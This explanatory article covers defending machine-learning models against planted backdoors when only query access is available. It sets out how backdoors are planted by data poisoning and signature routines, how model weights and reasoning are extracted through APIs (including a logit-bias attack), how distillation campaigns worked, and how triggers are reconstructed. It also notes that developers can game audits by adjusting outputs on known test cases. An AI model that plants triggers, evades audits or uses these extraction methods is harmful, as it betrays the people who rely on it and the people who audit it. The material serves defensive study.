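# Defending against backdoors in machine learning models with query access only

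## What is a backdoor, and who must defend without seeing inside the model?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine learning model and that appears only when an input contains a secret feature, called the trigger. Anyone who relies on a model that somebody else trained runs this risk, and many must defend against it with only query access (also known as black-box access). They can send inputs and see outputs, but they can't see the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, or the calculations in between.

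*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains the danger with the example of a bank that pays an outside provider, called Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier approves or refuses each application based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Before using it, the bank tests it on held-out data, a sample of applications that were not used in training, and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. This test is an easy and reliable way to measure accuracy on everyday applications, but a random sample will almost never contain a very rare input, and Snoogle can exploit that. It can build the classifier so that a tiny edit to any application, such as a change to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval, while the bank's accuracy figures stay the same. Snoogle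 can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants what to change, for example to request $20,013 instead of $20,000.

In this story the edit to the amount is the trigger, and approval is the target class, the label that a backdoored classifier gives to inputs carrying the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, define it as

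ASR = |{(x, y) ∈ D : f(x + Δ) = φ(y)}| / |D|

Here f is the model, D is a set of inputs x with their correct labels y, Δ is the trigger, and φ maps the correct label to the one the attacker wants. It may map every class to a single target or shift each class to the next; some attacks affect only one victim class. Most attacks need a rate above 95%. Because D includes inputs that already belong to the target class, a trigger with no effect still scores about 10% on an accurate classifier with ten equally common classes.

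The usual formula for stamping a trigger on an image, which Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, take as their starting point, is

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The original image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel value. The mask m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, and the pattern p is another list of d numbers between 0 and 1. The multiplication is position by position, so the triggered image x' takes its values from the pattern where m is 1 and keeps the original pixels everywhere else. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, and the mask for a trigger of one bright pixel in the bottom right corner has a single 1 and 783 zeros.

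This formula fits a patch or a sticker, and much of the research on defences assumes such a trigger. If m may also take values between 0 and 1, the formula covers a faint pattern blended into the whole picture. It does not cover a trigger that warps the image slightly, because warping adds no fixed pattern. Attackers have also used colour filters and, in face recognition, real sunglasses and earrings. In text, the trigger can be a character, a word or a whole sentence.

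### How an attacker plants one

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor attack by data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training examples. The attacker copies a share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the target label, adds them to the training set and trains the network more or less as usual. The network learns the ordinary connection between images and labels, and also a much simpler one between the trigger and the target class.

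Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with the single bright pixel as the trigger. They tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false target label. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's. On images with the trigger, they gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In a related attack, which made the network label each triggered digit as the next one up, poisoning 10% of the training set was enough.

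Their second test was closer to real life. They trained a traffic sign detector on 8,612 American images and used stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Each of the three backdoored detectors mistook more than 90% of stickered stop signs for speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Like the bank, a customer would not have discovered the backdoor through validation, because the validation set contains only clean images.

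Retraining part of the model does not necessarily help the customer either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% when the trigger was present, while a counterpart without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. To make the damage worse, they found the neurons that fired only when the trigger was present and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before the customer's retraining. Accuracy on triggered images then fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, to 68.3%, which an alert customer might notice.

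That last step involved no poisoned data. A provider who runs the training can alter its settings, write the parameters directly or, as NIST notes, change the network's source code or architecture. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how a provider can take any finished classifier and add a routine that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the signature is valid, the routine sets the output. The provider can do this without the training data. Such a backdoor is what *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) calls black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can tell the altered model from a clean one through queries alone.

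An outsider who only contributes data has fewer options and sometimes cannot choose the labels, because someone else assigns them. Clean-label attacks work under that restriction but need more poisoned samples.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, a better-known weakness. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a model give a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in models that nobody has sabotaged. An attacker using adversarial examples has to find a pattern that happens to fool the network, whereas someone planting a backdoor can choose the trigger freely and make it inconspicuous. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because neural networks are designed to recognise features and treat inputs that have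 them differently.

Anyone may find and use a natural adversarial example, but the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct work only for people who know a secret key. A malicious trainer can plant one even where proper training would have produced a model free of adversarial examples. Tampering with the random numbers used in training can be enough, so a proof that the provider ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data does not rule out a backdoor. The changes to the input can also be much smaller. For an input with d features, Goldwasser and colleagues put the size of a natural adversarial change at around √d and that of a backdoor change at around d^ε, where ε is a small positive number. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the sizes are 100 and about 2.5.

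Without seeing inside the model, it is harder to tell a planted backdoor from an accidental one. Suppose a defender finds a sticker that makes the model assign nearly every image to one class. The vendor may have planted this behavior, or the model may have learned it from data nobody tampered with. Popovic and colleagues treat any trigger with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. NIST cites a result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A customer can accept this ambiguity because the sticker is dangerous either way, but it is a problem for an auditor who has to decide whether the vendor cheated.

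### Owner, customer, auditor, attacker

The owner of a model holds its parameters and usually sells access to it. The customer builds on the model's answers. Dong and colleagues mention governments, hospitals and banks that buy systems for face recognition, medical image analysis and risk assessment. An outside auditor examines the model for the customer, a regulator or the owner. Owners tend to give customers and auditors only query access, partly because anyone with the parameters could copy the product. Dong and colleagues add that a customer who received the full model would often lack the skill to inspect it and would hire a third party, who would again be limited to queries for privacy reasons.

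The attacker can be almost anyone, including the vendor, as in the loan story. It can also be a participant in federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model by sending in updates, or a stranger who posts poisoned data online and waits for somebody to collect it. The person who presents the trigger need not be the one who planted it. Snoogle's clients, for example, are ordinary loan applicants.

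It matters a great deal whether the model's owner is the attacker. An owner who unknowingly trained on poisoned data is a victim, with full access to the model and every reason to search it. If the owner planted the backdoor, only the owner can use the strongest defences, and it does not want them to succeed. The owner also runs the interface through which everybody else tests the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases and leave the flaw in place. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulate a cruder trick, in which the developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. Most research on query-only defences makes the generous assumption that the interface returns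 the model's real responses even when the vendor is dishonest.

### What a defender gets to see

Query access varies in how much the classifier returns. At minimum, it returns a hard label, which is the class it has chosen and nothing else. *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, treats the ability to work from hard labels as a separate merit of a defence, with good reason. Suppose the loan classifier returns class probabilities, and an edit to an application raises the probability of approval from 0.38 to 0.41. A defender searching for a trigger can see that the edit moves the result towards approval. If the classifier returned only hard labels, the result would be "refuse" both before and after the edit, and the defender would learn almost nothing. The detection method of Dong and colleagues assumes access to probabilities for every class.

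Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Some APIs, the interfaces through which programs send queries, return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Others return only text, as is now the case for some leading models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request may ask for log-probabilities only when the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra does not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability fields as ignored in the compatibility layer that lets developers reach Claude models through OpenAI's software.

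Writers on audits disagree about where black-box access ends. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count log-probabilities as grey-box access, along with partial access to the model's internals, and reserve white-box access for full access to parameters and computations. Dong and colleagues treat class probabilities as ordinary black-box access. Goyal and colleagues divide the range from black-box to white-box access into levels, starting with the output alone, then raw scores or log-probabilities, then the network's last hidden layer, and so on inward. For backdoors, the practical dividing line is whether the vendor returns the information in reply to a query, so log-probabilities count as query access wherever an API provides them.

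*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least query access, because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues object that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, including backdoors. The two positions are compatible, because a query shows exactly what the model does with that input if the interface returns the model's real output, but a backdoor affects inputs that no auditor thought to send.

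A defender's options also depend on resources other than the model's output. One is clean data, meaning correctly labelled inputs known to carry no trigger. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes that the defender has some clean data under every threat model it considers. The bank would have past applications, but a customer who turned to a vendor for lack of data might have very little, so Dong and colleagues also try their method on synthetic images. A defender can also train shadow models, some with backdoors and some without, to learn how the two kinds differ. According to NIST, one such method needs thousands of shadow models, and few customers who outsource their training could train that many. Popovic and colleagues rule out shadow models from the start.

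Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits can keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results, and that two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Defenders can check a model before deployment or during use. A check before deployment has to find a trigger, or some trace of one, that the defender has never seen. A check during use is easier in one respect, because the attacker must at some point send the trigger. But it may come too late for the first victim, so Popovic and colleagues insist that the developer of a safety-critical system should inspect the model before deployment.

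### What is left without internal access

Most of the standard defences need something that the vendor keeps. Activation clustering groups the training examples by their activations, the intermediate values they produce inside the network, in the hope that the poisoned examples form their own cluster. It needs both the training set and access to the model's internals. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger by following gradients, which measure how the output changes with each small change to the input, and calculating them directly requires the parameters. Pruning removes suspicious neurons, and fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data. Both change parameters that the customer cannot modify. The customer cannot search the training data for poisoned examples if the vendor will not release it, and a search would miss a backdoor that the vendor wrote directly into the model. Popovic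 and colleagues compared about twenty earlier techniques and named only two, B3D (by Dong and colleagues) and AEVA, that could work before deployment with little data, a single copy of the model and queries alone.

This leaves a defender with three options. The first is to test the model by sending it well-chosen inputs and deciding from its answers whether it has a backdoor. The second is to screen its inputs, blocking or cleaning those that seem to contain a trigger before the model's answer has any effect. The third is to wrap the model in a procedure that makes a backdoor harmless whether or not anyone has found it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such wrapper, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. It needs only a constant number of queries and works as long as the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker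 who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger trigger.

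## Why do owners withhold a model's parameters?

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. If the file leaks, the owner has to compete with someone who paid for hardware but not for the data, computing and staff needed to create the model. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024), companies tend to justify their secrecy by saying that large models are expensive to train and that knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack.

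If the parameters leak, the owner also loses control over how people use the model, because nobody can recall the copies. While the model is available only through an API, the owner can charge for each query, turn customers away, ban abusers, fix faults or withdraw the model.

A model's safeguards are also easier to bypass once someone has its parameters. A language model learns during training to refuse certain requests, and separate programs on the owner's servers screen its inputs and outputs. Someone with the parameters can run the model without the screening programs, and can weaken the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies.

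The parameters may also reveal private training data. Some support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, keep some of their training examples as parameters, so a hospital that released one could be releasing patients' records. Neural networks don't store examples like this, but they can memorise some of them, and large language models have reproduced passages of their training text word for word. Owners can't easily know in advance how much a network has memorised. Queries can also extract memorised text, so withholding the parameters reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

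### What queries reveal about a simple classifier

If a model's answers are precise enough, withholding the parameters does not keep them secret. Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or to train a copy. Tramèr and co-authors showed in 2016, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, how little effort this can take for logistic regression, a simple classifier that banks have long used to score loan applications. It calculates the probability of approval as

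p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is a list of d features, w holds one weight for each feature, and b is a constant. The product w · x means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The attacker therefore has d + 1 unknowns to find. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

The attacker knows x and can compute the left-hand side, called the log-odds, from the model's answer, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters. If the queries are suitably chosen, d + 1 of them give as many independent equations as unknowns, and the attacker can solve for every parameter.

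Suppose the loan classifier used only two features, income and requested amount, each on a scale where 0 is the average. Three queries would be enough to copy it. For an applicant with average values of both, it returns 0.2689, with log-odds of −1, so b is −1. Raising income to 1 gives 0.7311, with log-odds of 1, so the weight on income is 2. Returning income to 0 and raising the amount to 1 gives 0.0759, with log-odds of −2.5, so the weight on the amount is −1.5.

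Rounding the probabilities does little to stop this. If the bank's provider rounded the three probabilities to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.08, the attacker would calculate parameters of −0.99, 1.99 and −1.45 instead of −1, 2 and −1.5, and the copy would still make almost all the same decisions. Rounding causes larger errors when a probability is close to 0 or 1. For example, 0.997 rounds to 1.00, whose log-odds are infinite. An attacker can avoid inputs that produce such probabilities, or send many more queries and fit the parameters to all the answers together, so that the rounding errors largely cancel out.

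Hard labels hide more. They show only whether w · x + b is above or below zero. Doubling every parameter would leave all the labels the same, so the attacker can never learn the overall scale of the parameters or reproduce the probabilities. But the attacker can still find the boundary between approval and refusal. The procedure is to take one approved and one refused application, ask about the point halfway between them, keep the half in which the answer changes, and repeat. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance, and d boundary points are generally enough to fix the whole boundary. For 100 features, that means about 2,000 hard labels instead of 101 exact probabilities. (This assumes that features can vary smoothly, as incomes do. Yes-or-no features take more work.)

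Exact recovery is much harder for neural networks. Carlini and colleagues describe earlier attacks that recovered small networks by making very small changes to the input and measuring how the output changed. These attacks fail on commercial language models, partly because the models take tokens as input, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. The models are also orders of magnitude larger, and their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

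### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues took another route and worked backwards from the output. For each prompt, a language model calculates a list of h hidden numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. Its last layer, a table of weights W, turns these into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of hidden numbers, and z is the list of scores, called logits, that the model converts into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width h. LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the smallest has a hidden width of 4,096.

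The scores therefore cannot vary freely. If h were 2, the list of scores for any prompt would lie on one flat plane, and any two lists pointing in different directions would be enough to describe all the others. For other values of h, the lists lie in a space of h dimensions. An attacker who collects more than h lists can find the hidden width by counting how many are independent. Because computers round their numbers, the attacker has to use a standard method called singular value decomposition to look for a sharp drop in size between the real dimensions and those that come from rounding. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number of significant dimensions stopped growing at 2,048, the true width. For GPT-2 Small the attack gave 757 instead of 768, but the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

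The same calculation recovers the last layer's weights, but each column of the recovered matrix is an unknown mixture of the true columns. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the usual transformer design, no one can determine the true columns from outputs alone.

No commercial API that they knew of returned the full list of scores. Several returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, however, and let customers add a number to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias that developers use to steer a model's output. The attacker adds the same large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five next to R, the token that was already in first place. If y stands for the log-probabilities that come back, then for each of the four tokens i

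z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query therefore reveals four scores relative to R, and repeating this across the vocabulary reveals the rest. The researchers tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed the widths they found but asked that two of the widths not be published.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
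|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The layer that Carlini and colleagues extracted is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, the corresponding layer holds about 131 million parameters, roughly 2% of the total. They saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. Even so, their attack was the first to extract precise information about the parameters of a deployed commercial transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

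In 2023, OpenAI had already removed an option that gave customers log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts and would have made the attack cheaper. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their results, both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggestions included removing logit bias, forbidding customers to combine it with log-probabilities, and adding noise to the scores. Removing log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker who can still set the bias can raise it until a token becomes the model's first choice, and work out the score from that. This took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 with log-probabilities.

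### Copying what a model can do

By 2026 the leading companies were mainly worried about another kind of copying, called distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model (the student) on the outputs of theirs (the teacher). The student can do the work about as well as the teacher, so the competitor has little need for the same parameters or the same answer to every question. Ordinary text is enough for distillation, so an owner that returns no probabilities is still exposed.

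Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude models on an industrial scale. It reports over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Together, the three had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or only around 700 per account. A busy developer could easily reach that number, so a limit on each account would have had to be very tight to stop them.

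Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The laboratories went through resellers that spread their traffic over many accounts and mixed it with other customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The laboratories' prompts concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. Such grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own attempts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

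In September, the US government extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and the FBI (2026) say that these companies and the three laboratories Anthropic had accused took billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

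The advisory says DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models, and those came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the general charge, because Anthropic gives separate evidence for it, such as matching payment methods and request data that led back to named researchers.

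Distillers most want a model's reasoning, which it writes out before its final answer. OpenAI keeps this reasoning hidden and shows users only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a post of September 30, 2026, describes how some users manipulated their interactions with the model so that hidden reasoning reappeared in a form they could read. They did not break the company's encryption or enter its databases. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw the first signs on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by July 28, when it shut the operation down, the number of users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a core group of them to people working for Moonshot AI but published no technical evidence for this, citing security.

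Both companies have tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps someone copy it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese business news site, reports that in Anthropic's test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, details OpenAI's experiment. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model on coding and defensive security tasks, one with the teacher's full reasoning and the other with summaries, followed by a little reinforcement learning. When both could reason at length, the student trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and the other scored 26.2%. When they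 were limited to about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on full reasoning scored 13.6% and the other 18.0%. Full reasoning therefore helps a copier under some conditions, but a copier without it can still get a capable student.

### What owners do to prevent copying

The oldest protection is to return less information. A classifier returns only hard labels or rounded probabilities, and a language model returns text without log-probabilities. The logistic regression example and the work of Carlini and colleagues show that this can greatly increase the number of queries needed to recover parameters. Returning less does little against distillation, because the student model learns from the text itself.

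Owners have published the most evidence for measures that protect hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This figure refers to reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. According to 许, new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with some of the latest models, older models cannot read newer models' reasoning, and a two-stage classifier looks for extraction attempts. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests.

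This is good evidence that the measures work on the extraction that Anthropic can see. The count excludes undetected campaigns, and a campaign that moved to another company's model would look like a success for the measures. Anthropic worries about such moves and has urged other developers to adopt similar defences.

OpenAI published a more controlled test in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026), a post describing its layered approach, which combines model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns and enforcement. Six AI models played the attacker, each adapting to the target's responses. As 日本時事新聞 reports, they recovered reasoning from earlier questions in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For the question currently being answered, the rate fell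 from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and its defences changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, and the post gives no rate for legitimate requests blocked by mistake. The blogger O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it so they can notice when an automated process is going wrong.

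Another approach is to let distillers have the output but make it worse for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, adjust the probabilities from which a model picks each next token, so that its reasoning remains useful to a reader but teaches a student model much less. Co-author Zico Kolter said in a talk of the same title that people could probably get around the method by filtering the output, and that it was not yet ready for use. The method also requires two extra passes through a smaller model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that simply instructing a language model to rewrite the reasoning had a strong effect on students without making the teacher's answers worse. The rewritten text can also carry a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that shows up in a student trained on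 it, which would help an owner prove copying.

These results may overstate how well the defences work. *The Distillation Game* compares passive students, which train on whatever they receive, with adaptive ones, which adjust to the defence. On two sets of mathematics problems, the adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability, and the paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop. The three US agencies nevertheless recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. If an owner mistook an auditor for a distiller, the auditor would be testing altered responses instead of the model's normal output.

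There is less evidence that account-level measures work. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudulent users exploited most, and it lowers the usage limits of accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test that isolates the effect of identity checks or rate limits. Both ban many accounts, and OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands a week. But Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that when Anthropic banned the accounts behind the campaigns it exposed in February, others replaced them within hours.

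Classifiers that look for suspicious traffic across accounts have caught some campaigns. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic looks for a huge volume of requests, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus on one ability. A defender who sends thousands of similar queries in search of a trigger could easily match that description.

Finally, owners forbid customers to train competing models on a model's outputs. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since November 20, ban the use of its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace its own. The ban applies even to people who don't train a model themselves. It is unlikely to deter companies that already use false accounts, but it does restrict customers who obey their contracts, and it gives the owner grounds for closing an account.

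All of this has drawbacks for the owner. Testifying to the US Senate in April, Helen Toner described a trade-off in AI companies' general efforts against misuse, between preventing it and making products easy to use (Toner, 2026). Distillers are also paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

### Theft or ordinary practice

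Google calls the distillation of its Gemini models intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In an April White House memo quoted by ASIS International, a security industry association, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of campaigns that exploit "American expertise and innovation". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as a threat to national security and as one of several Chinese efforts to get round US limits on chip exports.

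The companies object to others distilling their models without permission, not to distillation itself. Anthropic describes the technique as widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The three agencies also accept it as a useful research method.

"Theft" is an odd word for distillation, because the distiller takes no file and the owner keeps both the model and the payment for the queries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says more cautiously that adversarial distillation often violates a developer's terms of use or licence, which sounds more like a breach of contract. The false accounts and the evasion of regional restrictions are deceptive in their own right. Without them, the complaint is that a customer used answers it had paid for in a way the seller had forbidden. The Decoder finds it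 funny that Google and OpenAI should complain about data theft, presumably because they trained their own models on other people's work.

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that a student model can acquire its teacher's skill in biology or hacking without the teacher's refusals or the screening around it. The companies have a commercial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible, since a distiller chooses which of the teacher's answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. A student with those skills and no safeguards would be dangerous even if its maker had paid for every answer and broken no contract. The same would be true of a model trained from scratch and released without safeguards, so this safety argument concerns what developers release and doesn't settle whether distillation is theft.

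## Can queries alone reconstruct a hidden trigger?

A customer who suspects a backdoor can try to rebuild the trigger by testing candidates. To test one, the customer stamps it on some clean images and checks whether the model now puts nearly all of them in one class. Each test is easy, but choosing which candidates to test is hard. A black-and-white patch of 4 by 4 pixels can have 65,536 patterns and 625 positions on a 28-by-28 image, which makes about 41 million candidates even if the customer already knows the trigger's size and shape. Practical methods therefore use the model's answers to one candidate to choose a better one.

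### The smallest patch for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) set out the idea on which most later searches build. Changing enough pixels will move an image into any class. Even a clean classifier will label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if someone pastes a whole speed-limit sign over it. In a backdoored model, changing the trigger's few pixels is enough to reach the target class, whatever the rest of the image shows. The smallest patch that sends every image to the target class is therefore no bigger than the trigger, while other classes should need much bigger patches.

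For each class c, the defender searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

F(m, p; c) = ℓ(c, f(x')) + λ · |m|

averaged over a set of clean images. Here x' is the image with the candidate trigger stamped on it. The loss ℓ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class c, so it is close to 0 when the model is sure of c and grows as the probability falls. The second term, |m|, adds up the mask values. For a mask of zeros and ones, it is the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets how much a small patch matters compared with an effective one, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch still sends more than 99% of the clean images to c.

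The search gives one mask size per class, and the defender then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Wang and colleagues use

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. They suspect any class that has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

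Dong and colleagues list the sizes that Neural Cleanse found for one model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Rounded, they are 37.8, 20.5, 30.1, 36.3, 34.9, 34.7, 37.8, 44.8, 38.2 and 31.1. The median is 35.6 and the MAD is about 2.4, so the second class has an index of about 4.3 and the test reports a backdoor, although the model was clean. Neural Cleanse allows mask values anywhere between 0 and 1, and it had found a faint pattern, nothing like a sticker, spread over a large area. The pattern's many small values added up to a low total.

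In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts had one below 2. But on a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people's faces, the test also flagged 23 people who were not targets of the attack.

Neural Cleanse needs gradients because it has to set so many values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so the search must choose 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values. A defender who has the model's parameters can calculate in one backward pass how a small change in each of these 4,096 values would affect the loss. A defender with only queries could change one value at a time and measure the loss, but would have to test over 4,000 altered triggers, each on a whole batch of images, for every step of the search.

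### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

B3D, the method of Dong and colleagues, keeps the same objective and estimates the gradient from random trials. It doesn't store a single mask and pattern. For each pixel it stores a number θm that sets the probability of including the pixel in the mask, and for each colour value a number θp that sets the centre of a range of colours to try:

m = 1 with probability g(θm), otherwise 0

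p = g(θp + σε)

The function g(t) = (tanh t + 1)/2 squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, ε is random noise from a bell curve, and σ, which is 0.1 in the experiments, sets how widely the colours vary. At each step, B3D draws k random masks, stamps each on a batch of clean images, and computes the loss from the probabilities that the model returns. It then does the same with k random patterns. The two gradient estimates are

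Gm = (1/k) · Σ F(m_j, g(θp); c) · 2(m_j − g(θm))

Gp = (1/(kσ)) · Σ F(g(θm), g(θp + σε_j); c) · ε_j

and the update is

θm ← θm − η · Gm,  θp ← θp − η · Gp

where η is the step size. (B3D uses Adam, a standard version of this update that adapts the step size for each number.)

For example, suppose a pixel is currently in the mask with probability 0.5, and B3D draws two masks. The one that includes the pixel has a loss of 1, and the one that leaves it out has a loss of 3. The first contributes 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the sum and the second 3 × 2 × (−0.5) = −3, so the average is −1. The update subtracts this average, which raises θm and makes the pixel more likely to appear in later masks. Every mask varies all the pixels at once, so the estimate for any one pixel is noisy and the method needs many samples. Dong and colleagues used 50, and found that anything from 20 to 100 gave similar results.

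The MAD works poorly with only ten classes, so they extended the outlier test to also flag any mask smaller than a quarter of the median. They added the same rule to Neural Cleanse. The table shows the share of models that each method classified correctly. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and the ImageNet models covered only ten of ImageNet's classes.

| Image set | Models tested | Neural Cleanse | B3D | B3D with synthetic images |
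|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| GTSRB | 172 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 200 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

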